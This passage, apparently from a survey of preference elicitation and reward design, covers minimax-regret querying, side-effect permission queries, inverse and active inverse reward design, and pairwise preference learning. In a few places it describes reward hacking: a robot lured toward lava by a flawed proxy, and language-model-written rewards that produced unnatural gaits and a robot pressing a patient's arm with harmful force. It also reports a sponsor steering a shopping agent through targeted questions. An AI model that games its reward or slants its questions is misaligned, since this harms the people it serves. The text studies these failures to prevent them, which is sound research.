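The expected improvement avoids this by multiplying each improvement by the probability of the answer that produces it. If the assistant treats all values in a range as equally likely, its best question is "Is the rice worth at least 7?" A "yes" has probability 1/2 and lowers minimax regret from 4 to 3, so the expected improvement is 0.5. The best question about noodles is "Are the noodles worth at least 8?" A "yes" would lower minimax regret by 2 but has a probability of only 1/5, so the expected improvement is 0.4.

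Wang and Boutilier tested these rules on a simulated bidding agent that had to choose a low, medium or high bid for each of three goods. They measured utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and drew 40 random users. With expected improvement, the average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. With the plain average, it was still 0.18 after 40 questions, worse than choosing questions at random. The worst-case rule always stalled within five questions, at an average minimax regret of 0.8.

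The actual loss was usually much smaller than the guaranteed limit. With expected improvement, it fell below 0.1 after five questions and was close to zero after 20.

This rule uses probabilities to choose questions but minimax regret to choose the decision. If the probabilities are wrong, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but its limit on the loss still holds. Wang and Boutilier tested this with flights from Toronto to San Francisco, for users whose tastes were closely clustered. A system that wrongly assumed evenly spread tastes reduced regret very quickly. One that roughly approximated the true pattern found the best flight within four questions in every run.

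### Shortcuts for larger problems

Scoring every possible question is slow when an objective contains hundreds of numbers. Boutilier and colleagues therefore tested simpler rules, including the two from the previous section, in which every question is about the midpoint of a range. The halve-largest-gap rule uses the widest range of all, and the current-solution rule uses the widest range that affects the current minimax-regret choice or its worst-case rival.

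Halving limits the number of questions needed. If an objective has n separate values, n questions are enough to cut the widest range at least in half. Minimax regret cannot exceed the widest range, so if that range starts at m, about n × log₂(m/ε) questions are enough to reduce minimax regret to ε. For the three dishes, 12 questions guarantee a minimax regret of at most 10/16, or about 0.6.

The current-solution rule has no such guarantee. Its first question might be whether the noodles are worth at least 5, and neither answer would lower minimax regret immediately, because curry might still be worth 10. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this criticism of Boutilier's earlier regret-based work, which limits regret after the answers arrive but gives no advance limit on the number of questions needed. Gap-halving is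 an exception because it does give an advance limit.

In practice, the current-solution rule still did better than halving. In 45 small random problems, it reduced regret with almost as few questions as a much slower rule that calculated the average improvement from every midpoint question. Boutilier and colleagues also tested a car-rental problem with 150 utility values, in which the initial minimax regret was about 18% of the value of the best car. The current-solution rule reduced that regret to below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. In a real-estate problem, it reduced minimax regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Halving did worse partly because it asked about combinations of features that no available product had.

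Boutilier and colleagues concede that a hundred questions is too many for someone renting a car for the weekend, but they consider it reasonable for high-stakes decisions. The current-solution rule also took an average of 83 seconds to compute each question in the car problem, though stopping the calculation after five seconds produced questions that were virtually as good.

### From dishes to policies

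Regan and Boutilier extended this approach to tasks with many steps, where the system has to choose a policy. The unknowns are the rewards r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The system may know a range for each reward, or have other linear limits on the rewards from earlier answers or observed behaviour. Together these limits define a polytope, a flat-sided region with one dimension for each reward.

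As in the first section, f lists a policy's visitation frequencies f(s, a), which are how often it takes each action a in each state s. If each step counts 95% as much as the one before, a policy that repeats one action in one state forever has a frequency of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 for that state and action, and 0 for all others. The frequencies have to be consistent with how the world works, so a policy can visit a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. These conditions are linear equations, and the policy's value, r·f, is also linear in the frequencies.

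The minimax-regret problem is then

min over f of [max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)].

The system chooses a policy f. An imaginary adversary then chooses a reward function r from the candidate set and a rival policy g so that g outperforms f by as much as possible under r. Ordinary planning methods, which solve a task one step at a time, don't work here because they would let the adversary use a different reward function at each step, while the person has only one.

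There are far too many pairs of g and r to check them all. Regan and Boutilier instead use constraint generation, which builds up a short list of the pairs that matter:

1. The master problem finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the pairs already on the list.
2. The subproblem searches the whole candidate set for the pair that makes this policy look worst.
3. If that pair causes no more regret than the master problem calculated, the policy is the minimax-regret choice. Otherwise, the pair joins the list and the process repeats.

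The original dinner table shows how this works. With an empty list, the master problem can pick any dish, say noodles, with an apparent regret of 0. The subproblem finds that an allergic guest (u4) would lose 8 points compared with rice, so this pair joins the list. The master problem now picks rice, again with an apparent regret of 0. The subproblem replies with noodles under u1, where rice loses 4. With both pairs on the list, the master problem still picks rice, now with a regret of 4, and the subproblem can't find anything worse. The method has needed only two of the 12 possible pairs. (This assumes that the assistant orders a single dish. Visitation frequencies also allow random mixtures, so the full method would find the mixture with a maximum regret of about 2.9 from the first section.)

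The master problem is a linear program and can be solved quickly. The subproblem is slow because the adversary chooses both r and g, and the formula multiplies them. Regan and Boutilier make it solvable by adding a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which records whether the rival policy takes that action. A problem with 10 states and five actions needs 50 of these variables, and computing time rises steeply as the number of states grows.

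Their shortcut lets these variables take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear program as well. The reward function it finds is still one the person could hold, but another may produce more regret. The calculated minimax regret can therefore be too low, though in tests on random problems the average error was well under 10%. An error of this size does little harm when the system is choosing its next question, but it matters more when the system stops asking and the calculated regret serves as a guarantee of the most its policy can lose.

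### Which reward to ask about

Halving works as before and asks about the reward with the widest range. For policies, the current-solution rule also takes into account how often a reward would be collected. If Δ(s, a) is the width of the range for r(s, a), the rule asks about the action and state with the largest value of

max{f(s, a) × Δ(s, a), g(s, a) × Δ(s, a)},

where f is the current minimax-regret policy and g is the adversary's rival. A range only 0.1 wide can change a policy's value by 2 points if the policy has a frequency of 20 there. A range 5 wide changes it by just 0.05 points if the frequency is 0.01. The rule ignores rewards that neither policy would ever collect.

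Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, the system had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per reward. Minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proved that the system had found an optimal policy.

Under the current-solution rule, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end. Halving reduced them to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. The current-solution rule led to no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. The comparison of questions X and Y showed the same difference between learning about a person and improving a decision.

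A larger test involved a data centre that had to divide three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 90 states and 10 actions, and therefore 900 rewards. Each server had to run heavy simulations to answer a question about its own utility, so unnecessary questions wasted computation even with no person involved. With the current-solution rule, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the questions covered only 106.5 different rewards on average, or 12% of the total.

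Regan and Boutilier also ran the current-solution rule with maximin policies instead of minimax-regret policies. In the server problem, the maximin version asked about 68% of the rewards and still produced worse policies. In the random problems, except in the very early stages, the regret version even achieved a higher guaranteed value, which is what maximin tries to maximise. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to minimax regret directing questions towards the rewards with the greatest impact.

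The box of dinner values suggests why. Suppose the guest is the noodle lover from the first section, who values noodles at 10, curry at 8 and rice at 6. Maximin picks rice, so the maximin version asks only whether rice is worth at least 7, then at least 6.5, and so on. The guest keeps saying no, the guaranteed value stays at 6, and maximum regret stays at 4.

The regret version also compares rice with a rival, so the assistant can ask about noodles. (Curry could produce equally large regret, so assume that the assistant breaks ties in favour of noodles.) The guest confirms that noodles are worth at least 5 and then at least 7.5. The assistant switches to noodles, which now have a guaranteed value of 7.5 and a maximum regret of 2.5. Maximin doesn't compare its policy with a rival, so it can't identify neglected options that might be better. In a task with 90 states, even one cautious policy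 can visit many of them, which probably helps explain why the maximin version asked about so many rewards with so little effect.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a similar weighting in a different setting, where a learning system can obtain only a limited number of reward labels. Its regret bound depends on how uncertain the rewards are along the best policy's path. Since that policy is unknown, the method estimates the path and picks the label that most reduces uncertainty along the estimated path.

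### What people would have to answer

Simulated users who never made a mistake gave all the answers in these elicitation experiments. Regan and Boutilier leave wrong answers to future work, but they suggest that the system can interpret "I'm not sure" as meaning that the reward is close to the number in the question.

Real people may also find the questions difficult to understand. A person who is asked how good it is for a robot to be in the kitchen may rate it highly because the robot can make coffee there. But the rating should cover only being in the kitchen, because the system adds the reward for the coffee separately. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their method doesn't address this confusion. Asking people to compare whole policies would avoid it, but Regan and Boutilier expect such comparisons to be mentally demanding.

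Outcomes with many features are also hard to compare, since people struggle to weigh more than five or six features at once. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, propose asking about a few features at a time. A person choosing a car might consider only the engine and gearbox, with related features held at some familiar setting, and say whether they prefer one combination to a gamble between the best and worst combinations. The answers show how combinations rank within that group of features, but not how much the group matters compared with, say, the colour and the seats. The system also needs a few questions about complete cars to put the groups on a common scale.

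Whoever designs the system also gains influence by choosing the questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests a simulated shopping agent in a market with a sponsor. The agent asks one question and certifies its choice if the maximum regret is then at most 0.05. In 40 test cases, the agent certified its choice 34 times after neutral questions but only 16 times after targeted ones. The sponsor's option was the best in 16 of the 40 cases, but with targeted questions the agent certified it in only four of them. When the agent followed each failed certification with a neutral question, the average regret fell to 0.0008, the same as if it had asked the neutral question first. The regret check therefore caught the weak questions here, though the agent needed an extra question in 60% of cases. The check assumes that the shopper answers honestly and that the agent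 has the right form of utility function.

Even a correct limit on regret applies only to the options that were available when it was calculated. Suppose the dinner assistant has learned that noodles are worth at least 9, so ordering them loses at most 1 point. If the kitchen then runs out of noodles, minimax regret goes back to 4, because the assistant has learned nothing about curry or rice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* makes this objection in general terms and aims instead to estimate the person's weights accurately.

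Regan and Boutilier assume that the system knows how its actions affect the world and is unsure only about the rewards. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) instead defines minimax regret over a finite list of possible tasks, which can differ in their rewards, the effects of actions, and the starting conditions. Questions about what a person wants could remove only part of the uncertainty about the task.

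### Asking permission for side effects

Sometimes a system knows its goal and how much each plan costs, but not which side effects the person would mind. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), describe a robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. It could take a shortcut over a clean carpet, move a box that might contain something fragile, or open a door. The user hasn't said whether the robot may change the state of the carpet, box or door, so it treats each of these features as locked, meaning it must not change them, until the user says otherwise.

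The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. If it could change anything, it would cross the carpet. If the carpet were off limits, its best route would move the first box and open the door. If the first box were off limits too, it would move a second box and open the door, and if the carpet and both boxes were off limits, it would only open the door. No combination of permissions would make it touch the third box or another door, so it never needs to ask about them. The algorithm finds the features worth asking about by treating more and more combinations of the features it has already encountered as off limits. In this example, it can skip 11 of the 16 combinations because it already knows the best route for them.

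The user will answer only one query, covering at most k features, so the robot has to choose which ones to include. Zhang and colleagues use minimax regret for this, but here the regret belongs to the query. It measures how much better the robot could have done by asking about a different set of features. Suppose the routes take the following times:

| Route | Permission needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
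| Across the carpet | Carpet | 4 minutes |
| Past the first box | First box and door | 6 minutes |
| Past the second box | Second box and door | 7 minutes |
| Around the boxes | Door | 10 minutes |
| Long detour | None | 20 minutes |

If the robot can ask about one feature, it should choose the carpet. At worst, the carpet is locked and the door is free, and asking about the door instead would have saved 10 minutes. Asking about the door could waste 16 minutes, because the carpet might have been free. If the robot can ask about two features, it should choose the carpet and the door. At worst, the carpet is locked while the first box and the door are free, and asking about the first box and the door would have saved another 4 minutes. Asking about any other pair could waste at least 14 minutes.

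Checking every set of k features takes too long when there are many. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts with one set and finds the route that an adversary would use to make that set look worst. It adds the features on that route to a pool and tries other sets from the pool, skipping any that would be no better against a route it has already found. When no new features appear, the best set found so far is a minimax-regret query.

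Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a 6 × 6 grid with 10 carpets. In every comparison with an exhaustive search, their algorithm found an equally good query, and it was faster than the search for larger k. A greedy method, which builds the query by repeatedly adding the features of the most promising route, did almost as well when k was small. When k approached the number of carpets, even random questions worked well. The algorithm's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of 10 relevant carpets.

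The greedy method tends to be too optimistic. In another version of the task, the user might allow the robot to open a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. The greedy method uses both parts of its query on this door, based on the best case, in which the robot can open it and leave it open. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so the minimax-regret query covers the door and the carpet instead.

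A badly chosen query can slow this robot down but can't make it unsafe, because the robot still changes only what the user has allowed. Its safety depends on the user answering correctly and on the robot having a feature for everything that matters. If the robot's description of the building doesn't include the cat, the robot won't ask whether the open door might let the cat out.

### When no safe plan is known

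In the 2018 method, the robot tries to improve on a plan that is already safe, but it may not have one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let the robot ask about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or can prove that none exists. If none exists, the robot tells the user it can't do the task safely. They assign each feature a probability of being free and minimise the expected number of questions, so this method doesn't use minimax regret.

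In one of their examples, two routes lead to the switch. Both go through the same obstacle, say a door, and each then has its own, say a red carpet or a blue one. The door has a 50% chance of being free and each carpet has a 60% chance. The robot does better to ask about the door first, because if the door is locked, neither route is possible and the robot can stop. This takes an average of 1.7 questions, compared with 2.24 for the seemingly natural strategy of picking the route most likely to be allowed and asking about its most promising obstacle, which would be a carpet.

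Zhang and colleagues build this reasoning into a score. A safe route exists if the door is free and at least one carpet is free, so the robot has two requirements to satisfy. To prove that no safe route exists, it has to find a locked feature on each of the two routes. The score for a feature is

P(free) × (share of requirements it would satisfy) + P(locked) × (share of routes it would block).

The door would satisfy one of the two requirements or block both routes, so it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Each carpet scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

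This score can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door has a 90% chance of being free but each carpet has only a 10% chance, the door still scores highest, and the robot needs an average of 2.71 questions. Asking about the carpets first would reduce the average to 2.09, because they will probably block both routes. Another version of the score, which takes more computation, estimates how many questions would remain after each outcome and weights each estimate by the outcome's probability. With this version, the robot asks about a carpet first here.

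In simulated 6 × 6 rooms with up to 14 carpets, a robot using either score needed almost as few questions as one using the best possible strategy, and the score that takes more computation did slightly better. Calculating the best strategy exactly took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Zhang and colleagues also tried 10 × 10 rooms with 40 carpets, which were too large for an exact calculation. They gave the robot five seconds to search for routes before each question, so it often worked from an incomplete list. With the score that takes more computation, it still came closest to a hypothetical robot that knew all the answers in advance and asked only the questions needed to confirm them.

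## Active inverse reward design

In the methods in the previous section, the system asks about one reward or one side effect at a time. But designers usually write a whole reward function, watch what the system does, and revise the function until the behaviour looks right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how a system can treat the finished function as evidence about what the designer wants. Mindermann and colleagues then replaced the designer's trial and error with a series of questions that the system chooses.

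### What a written reward function reveals

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the training environment, the place where they test them. Let w̃ be the weights Alice writes, w* the weights that describe what she really wants, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. That behaviour is worth w*·φ̃ to her, and the probability that she writes w̃ is

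P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃).

The number β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she writes reward functions at random, and at a very high β she almost always writes one that produces the best possible behaviour. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior over w*. Since the formula depends only on the behaviour a reward function leads to in training, the system learns the same thing from any two that lead to the same behaviour.

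To get a probability, the system has to divide the exponential by the sum of the same expression over every reward function Alice could have written. Otherwise, an objective that gave every behaviour a million points would look like an excellent explanation for anything she wrote.

Suppose the dinner guest writes a utility function for the assistant and tests it on an evening when the kitchen has only noodles and rice. The guest writes u1 (noodles 10, curry 8, rice 6), and the assistant orders noodles. The guest could also have written u2 or u3, which lead to noodles as well, or u4, which leads to rice. If the true objective is u, the probability of writing u1 is therefore

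e^(βu(noodles)) / (3e^(βu(noodles)) + e^(βu(rice))).

With β = 0.5, this is 0.32 under u1, 0.30 under u2, 0.31 under u3 and 0.02 under u4. If the four candidates were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities become 34%, 31%, 33% and 2%. The assistant has almost ruled out the allergy, but it still can't tell whether the guest prefers noodles or curry, even though the written function puts noodles two points ahead. Curry wasn't on the menu, so the test gave the guest no reason to check that number.

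In larger problems the sum takes a lot of computation, because the system has to work out the best behaviour under every reward function in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over only a random sample of the reward functions. The other applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated the behaviour β times.

### Planning with the posterior

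The robot in the first section samples weight vectors from this posterior and picks the path with the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the minimum separately at each step:

max over ξ of Σ over t of [min over w in W of w·φ(s_t)],

where s_t is the state at step t. This lets the worst-case objective change from one step to the next, although Alice has only one objective, so it is more cautious than it needs to be. It still worked substantially better in preliminary tests, probably because the sample was small. A minimum over the whole path needs a single vector in the sample that penalises every dangerous terrain at once. With a minimum at each step, it is enough that some vector penalises each one.

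The same planner helped against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a flaw in the reward function without doing what the designer wants. The robot had two sensors, which gave matching readings of the terrain during training. In the new environment, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took the proxy literally could drive to the lava if the proxy relied on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot had learned that a reward based on either sensor would explain the training behaviour equally well, so it headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors.

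In a harder test, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements for each map square. It still entered lava less often than the literal robot. Both did worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake a lava square for a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the reward functions in these tests at random or picked them by hand, so none came from a real designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tried the idea with people. They asked 30 online participants to set reward weights with sliders for a grid world, and another 60 to set them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Participants either looked for one reward function that worked in every training environment or wrote a separate one for each. In the second case, the system multiplied the likelihoods of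 the separate functions to infer a common objective.

Writing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Treating the single shared function as evidence instead of taking it literally also reduced its regret, but by less. However, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the behaviour to aim for, while a real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

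### Why the best flight hides a preference

A finished reward function mostly reveals which behaviour is best in the training environment. The flight example from the first section shows what this leaves out. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight, and her program chooses among three flights:

| Flight | Stop | Overnight | Price plus inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | $14 |
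| $7 | no | yes | $10 |
| $8 | yes | no | $13 |

The $7 flight is best, and once Alice has added the penalty for stops, her program picks it. Suppose the system already has the cost to her of a stop, $5, but not the cost of an overnight flight, n dollars. Because she is satisfied with the $7 flight, 7 + n is at most 13, which is the $8 fare of the other flight plus $5 for its stop. So n is at most 6. It could still be zero, in which case the program should take any overnight flight that saves a dollar.

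Mindermann and colleagues learn more from Alice by leaving her favourite out of the options. The system offers two reward functions that both ignore stops. One mainly penalises price and picks the $6 flight, while the other mainly penalises overnight flights and picks the $8 one. Alice likes neither, but she prefers the $8 flight. Both flights have a stop, so her answer means that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price. If she answers without error, n lies between 2 and 6.

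The advantage grows with the number of possible behaviours. A designer who only names the best of N behaviours can give N different answers. By comparing the behaviours in pairs, she can reveal their complete order, and there are N! (N × (N − 1) × … × 1) possible orders.

### Building a query

In active inverse reward design, a discrete query is a small set of complete reward functions, and the designer picks the one whose behaviour in the training environment she likes best. The system chooses each query by its information gain and builds it greedily:

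1. Draw a pool of reward functions at random and work out the behaviour each produces in the training environment.
2. Put one of them, chosen at random, into the query.
3. Add the one that raises the query's information gain most, and repeat until the query has K members.
4. Ask the designer which member is best.
5. Update the posterior and go back to step 2.

A pool of 100 reward functions contains over 75 million different sets of five, but the greedy method evaluates only a few hundred sets. Keeping the pool small does little harm, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The system does all its planning before the designer answers any questions. The true objective doesn't have to be in the pool, because the pool supplies only the options, and the system keeps a separate, much larger set of candidate objectives.

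The update uses the likelihood from inverse reward design, except that the sum now covers only the members of the query. Let V(w, r) be the value, under candidate objective r, of the behaviour that reward function w produces. If the designer picks w from the query Q, then

P(r | w) ∝ P(r) × exp(βV(w, r)) / Σ over w′ in Q of exp(βV(w′, r)).

This is the logistic answer model from the section on measuring questions, with β in place of γ. It also takes much less computation than the original version because the sum has only a few terms.

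An answer therefore shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out. Suppose β is 0.5, values are in dollars, and n is equally likely to be 0, 3 or 6. Alice would then choose the $8 flight with probability 0.27, 0.62 or 0.88, so her choice of that flight changes the probabilities of the three values from a third each to 15%, 35% and 50%. The value 6 now has the highest probability, although the true value is 3, because the more Alice dislikes overnight flights, the more likely she is to give this answer. The system needs to ask further questions to correct this.

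### Tuning a few weights

Two reward functions can be hard to compare because they can produce behaviours that differ in many ways at once. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also introduced feature queries, in which the designer tunes the weights of one or a few features while the system holds the others fixed. They imagine the designer moving a slider and watching the behaviour change.

How much the system learns from Alice's answer depends heavily on the values of the fixed weights. Suppose price has a weight of −1, stops have a weight of 0, and Alice controls the penalty for overnight flights. The program picks the $6 flight if the penalty is below 2 and the $8 flight if it is above 2, so she sets the slider above 2 and reveals the same preference as before. If the system had instead fixed the weight of stops at its true value of −5, the program would pick her favourite $7 flight at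 every penalty below 6. She would leave the slider somewhere in that range, and the system would learn nothing new.

The system has to choose which features to free and what weights to give the rest. It picks the free features greedily. It sets the fixed weights by trying random values, then adjusting them in small steps that increase the information gain. Even the slowest settings took only a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

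Mindermann and colleagues build their questions from reward functions instead of asking the designer to compare behaviours directly. They argue that reward functions form a smaller and better organised space to search, and that a slider covers many options without overwhelming the designer. Each behaviour she sees is the best one under some objective, so it should make more sense to her than a random one. Their experiments didn't test whether these questions are easier or more efficient than direct comparisons.

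### The experiments

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a program picked one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the other, a robot moved around a 10 × 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects. It had to approach "hot" objects and avoid "cold" ones. The features were its distances from the objects.

Most runs started with a million equally likely candidate objectives with weights between −9 and 9. The simulated designer answered 20 queries about one training environment. After each answer, the experimenters measured the system's regret when it planned in 100 new environments using the average reward function under its posterior.

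"Active Inverse Reward Design" first compares randomly chosen queries of different sizes. The largest query contained every candidate reward function, which amounts to ordinary inverse reward design. This was too slow with a million candidates, so the experiment used 10,000. The large query did best at first, but repeating it soon stopped helping because earlier answers had already established roughly which behaviour was best in training. After about five questions, small queries had lower regret than the large one.

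Choosing the questions actively helped further. With queries of five reward functions, greedy selection did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random queries, and both did much better than a single random query or full inverse reward design. The advantage over random queries grew over successive questions, probably because a random question is unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remains. For feature queries, choosing both the free features and the fixed weights worked best, but choosing only the free features and setting all other weights to zero also worked well.

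In another test, the true objective was quadratic, so it also depended on hundreds of products of pairs of features. The designer still saw only linear reward functions, but the system could infer the quadratic objective because it learns from the behaviour the designer prefers, not from the weights that produced it. A version that wrongly assumed a linear objective became very certain, as measured by entropy, but had high regret in new environments. Low uncertainty is therefore a poor sign of success when the candidate set has the wrong form.

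Discrete queries with more options led to less total regret over the whole series of questions. But the simulated designer was just as accurate with many options as with few, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic.

### What the results leave open

The simulated designer drew her answers from the same model that the system used to interpret them, with the same β of 0.5. The experiments therefore show how well the method works when its assumptions about people are exactly right. Mindermann and colleagues did not run a user study, and they expect β to need tuning for each application. The system learns less than it could from each answer if β is too low, and draws overly strong conclusions if it is too high.

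The method doesn't try to limit the worst possible loss either. It chooses questions by information gain, so in the dinner example it would ask question X, even though question Y leads to better dinners both on average and in the worst case. It then acts on the posterior mean. With linear rewards, a behaviour's average value equals its value under the average weights, so the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of behaviour. The dinner assistant ordered a peanut dish despite the possible allergy for the same reason.

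Features that are missing from the training environment cause a more serious problem, because no question about behaviour there can reveal what they are worth. If Alice's lawn has no lava, every path scores zero on lava, and the weight on lava keeps its original range from −9 to 9. The average of that range is 0, so a robot that acts on the posterior mean will cross lava as if it were harmless. The risk-averse robot from 2017 would have driven round it. Later work combined the newer method's questions with the older planner.

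### Proposing new environments

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer answers by writing a reward function. After each revision, the system proposes another environment to test it in, choosing the one from which it expects to learn most about her objective. She then revises her function so that it works in all the environments so far, or writes one for the new environment only. The designer can discover the problem of lava this way before the robot is deployed, provided the simulator includes lava.

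He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge across a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The development set had about 274,000 possible arrangements, and the system compared 64 of them before each proposal. To save time, it assumed the designer's next reward function would be exactly right. Each proposal still took about four minutes.

In tests with simulated designers, the method's posterior mean had significantly lower regret in new traffic situations than the posterior means obtained by proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. The simulated designers were much less reliable than the inference assumed (their β was at most 0.1, while the inference used 1), so the method tolerated at least this error in its model of their answers.

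The current reward function also tended to fail in the chosen environments. In one example, it led to a crash on a road with only two other cars. The crowded scenes often looked alike and exposed fewer failures, probably because the designer had already dealt with their difficulties.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true objectives, so the researchers counted how often the car broke seven rules, such as those against speeding, colliding or leaving the road. The actively chosen environments led to the fewest violations. In some of the scenes that experts rated as most revealing, the car broke none of the rules, for instance when it narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for rule violations alone would have overlooked these scenes.

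The approach depends on a good supply of test environments. He and Dragan warn that if the real world differs drastically from the development set, the car can still fail in ways nobody anticipated. The designer may add a new feature along the way, but the system then has to reinterpret all her earlier reward functions with that feature included.

### Batches of environments and cautious planning

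In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) keeps the small queries of the 2018 method but asks each one in several environments. A deployed system collects the environments it encounters into a batch, and for each one the designer says which of the offered reward functions works best. The posterior then carries over to the next batch.

He compared this with active inverse reward design on 12 × 12 grids, again with simulated answers. Since one query now needs several answers, the fair comparison is the number of answers:

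| Setup | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| One environment | Near-optimal after about 50, never exact |
| Batches of 5 environments, 5 queries each | 30 (6 queries) |
| Batches of 5 environments, 1 query each | 15 (3 queries) |
| Batches of 10 environments, 3 queries each | 10 (1 query) |

In the last three setups, the system found the true reward function exactly. Asking a second question in a new environment seems to help more than asking it in the old one. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the system reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. His way of choosing queries took less computation than the best ones from 2018, which may have limited the performance of both methods.

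Asking the designer for a single answer that covered the whole batch failed completely, though it would have meant less work for the designer. The same reward function can be best in one environment and worst in another, and the posterior never converged on one objective.

Liampas also restored the cautious planning of the original method. He tried taking the worst reward for each state among 10 or 100 posterior samples, and subtracting the variance of the reward from its average. A mild variance penalty gave the best balance, whereas a heavy penalty or the worst of 100 samples could keep the robot near its starting point. The planner with the mild penalty took more predictable actions than one that maximised the average. This reduced the risk early on, when the system had learned little about the reward, but the planner gave up a lot of reward by choosing very safe routes. Its regret fell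 only at about the time when the ordinary planner became optimal too, so the improvement came from the answers to the questions, not from the caution.

### More recent relatives

Most of the closest methods from 2026 do not ask people to choose between reward functions. *CRED* (2026) designs environments in which comparisons between two behaviours are especially informative. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps a region of possible weights and narrows it with preference questions, much like the regret-based methods in the previous section.

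In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask an expert to demonstrate a task under conditions that their system chooses, such as the friction or weight of the objects a robot handles. They measure success by the largest loss in any of the available environments. The system first tries each environment in turn. After that, it picks the one where past demonstrations give the least information about the parts of the reward that matter there.

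Villin and colleagues prove that this quantity, which they also call information gain, limits the loss in each environment once the system has a reasonable first estimate. Seeking information therefore reduces a worst case here, unlike in the dinner example. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, provided the expert behaves as the model assumes. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

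Much reward design now happens with little human involvement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes several reward functions, trains a policy on each, and revises the most successful. (The paper abbreviates iterative reward design to IRD, which is also the usual abbreviation for inverse reward design.) Most of these systems measure success by a benchmark score or another model's assessment of a video, so they can miss an unstated wish just as Alice did.

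Two of the paper's authors watched the resulting behaviour and rated how natural it looked. Of 67 policies for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

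## Choosing which behaviours people compare

In active inverse reward design, every option in a question is a complete reward function. A system can instead show someone two behaviours, such as two short videos of a car changing lanes, and ask which they prefer. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) took this approach in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* because people often struggle to demonstrate a task, for instance with a robot arm that has many joints, and struggle even more to put a number on how good a movement is.

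The answer to such a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so it matters which two behaviours the system shows. Some researchers choose pairs to narrow down the weights in the person's reward function, while others choose pairs to improve what the robot does, even if most of the weights stay unknown.

### Removing as many candidates as possible

Sadigh and colleagues choose comparisons by volume removal. The candidate weight vectors fill a region, each point in it has some probability, and every answer removes part of the total. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the calculation. They use the logistic answer model, so a person with weights w picks behaviour A over behaviour B with probability

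P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))),

where φ(A) and φ(B) list the features of the two behaviours. If the person picks A, the system multiplies the probability of each w by P(A | w). The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The system looks for the pair that solves

max over A and B of min{E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)]},

where E is the average over the current distribution of w. The minimum means that only the less helpful answer counts. This is a worst case over answers, though it concerns the number of candidates removed and has nothing to do with how badly the robot might behave.

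Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the current distribution. (Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000.)
2. Search for the pair of behaviours with the highest score on this sample.
3. Show the pair to the person.
4. Multiply the probabilities by the likelihood of the answer, scale them to add up to 1, and start again.

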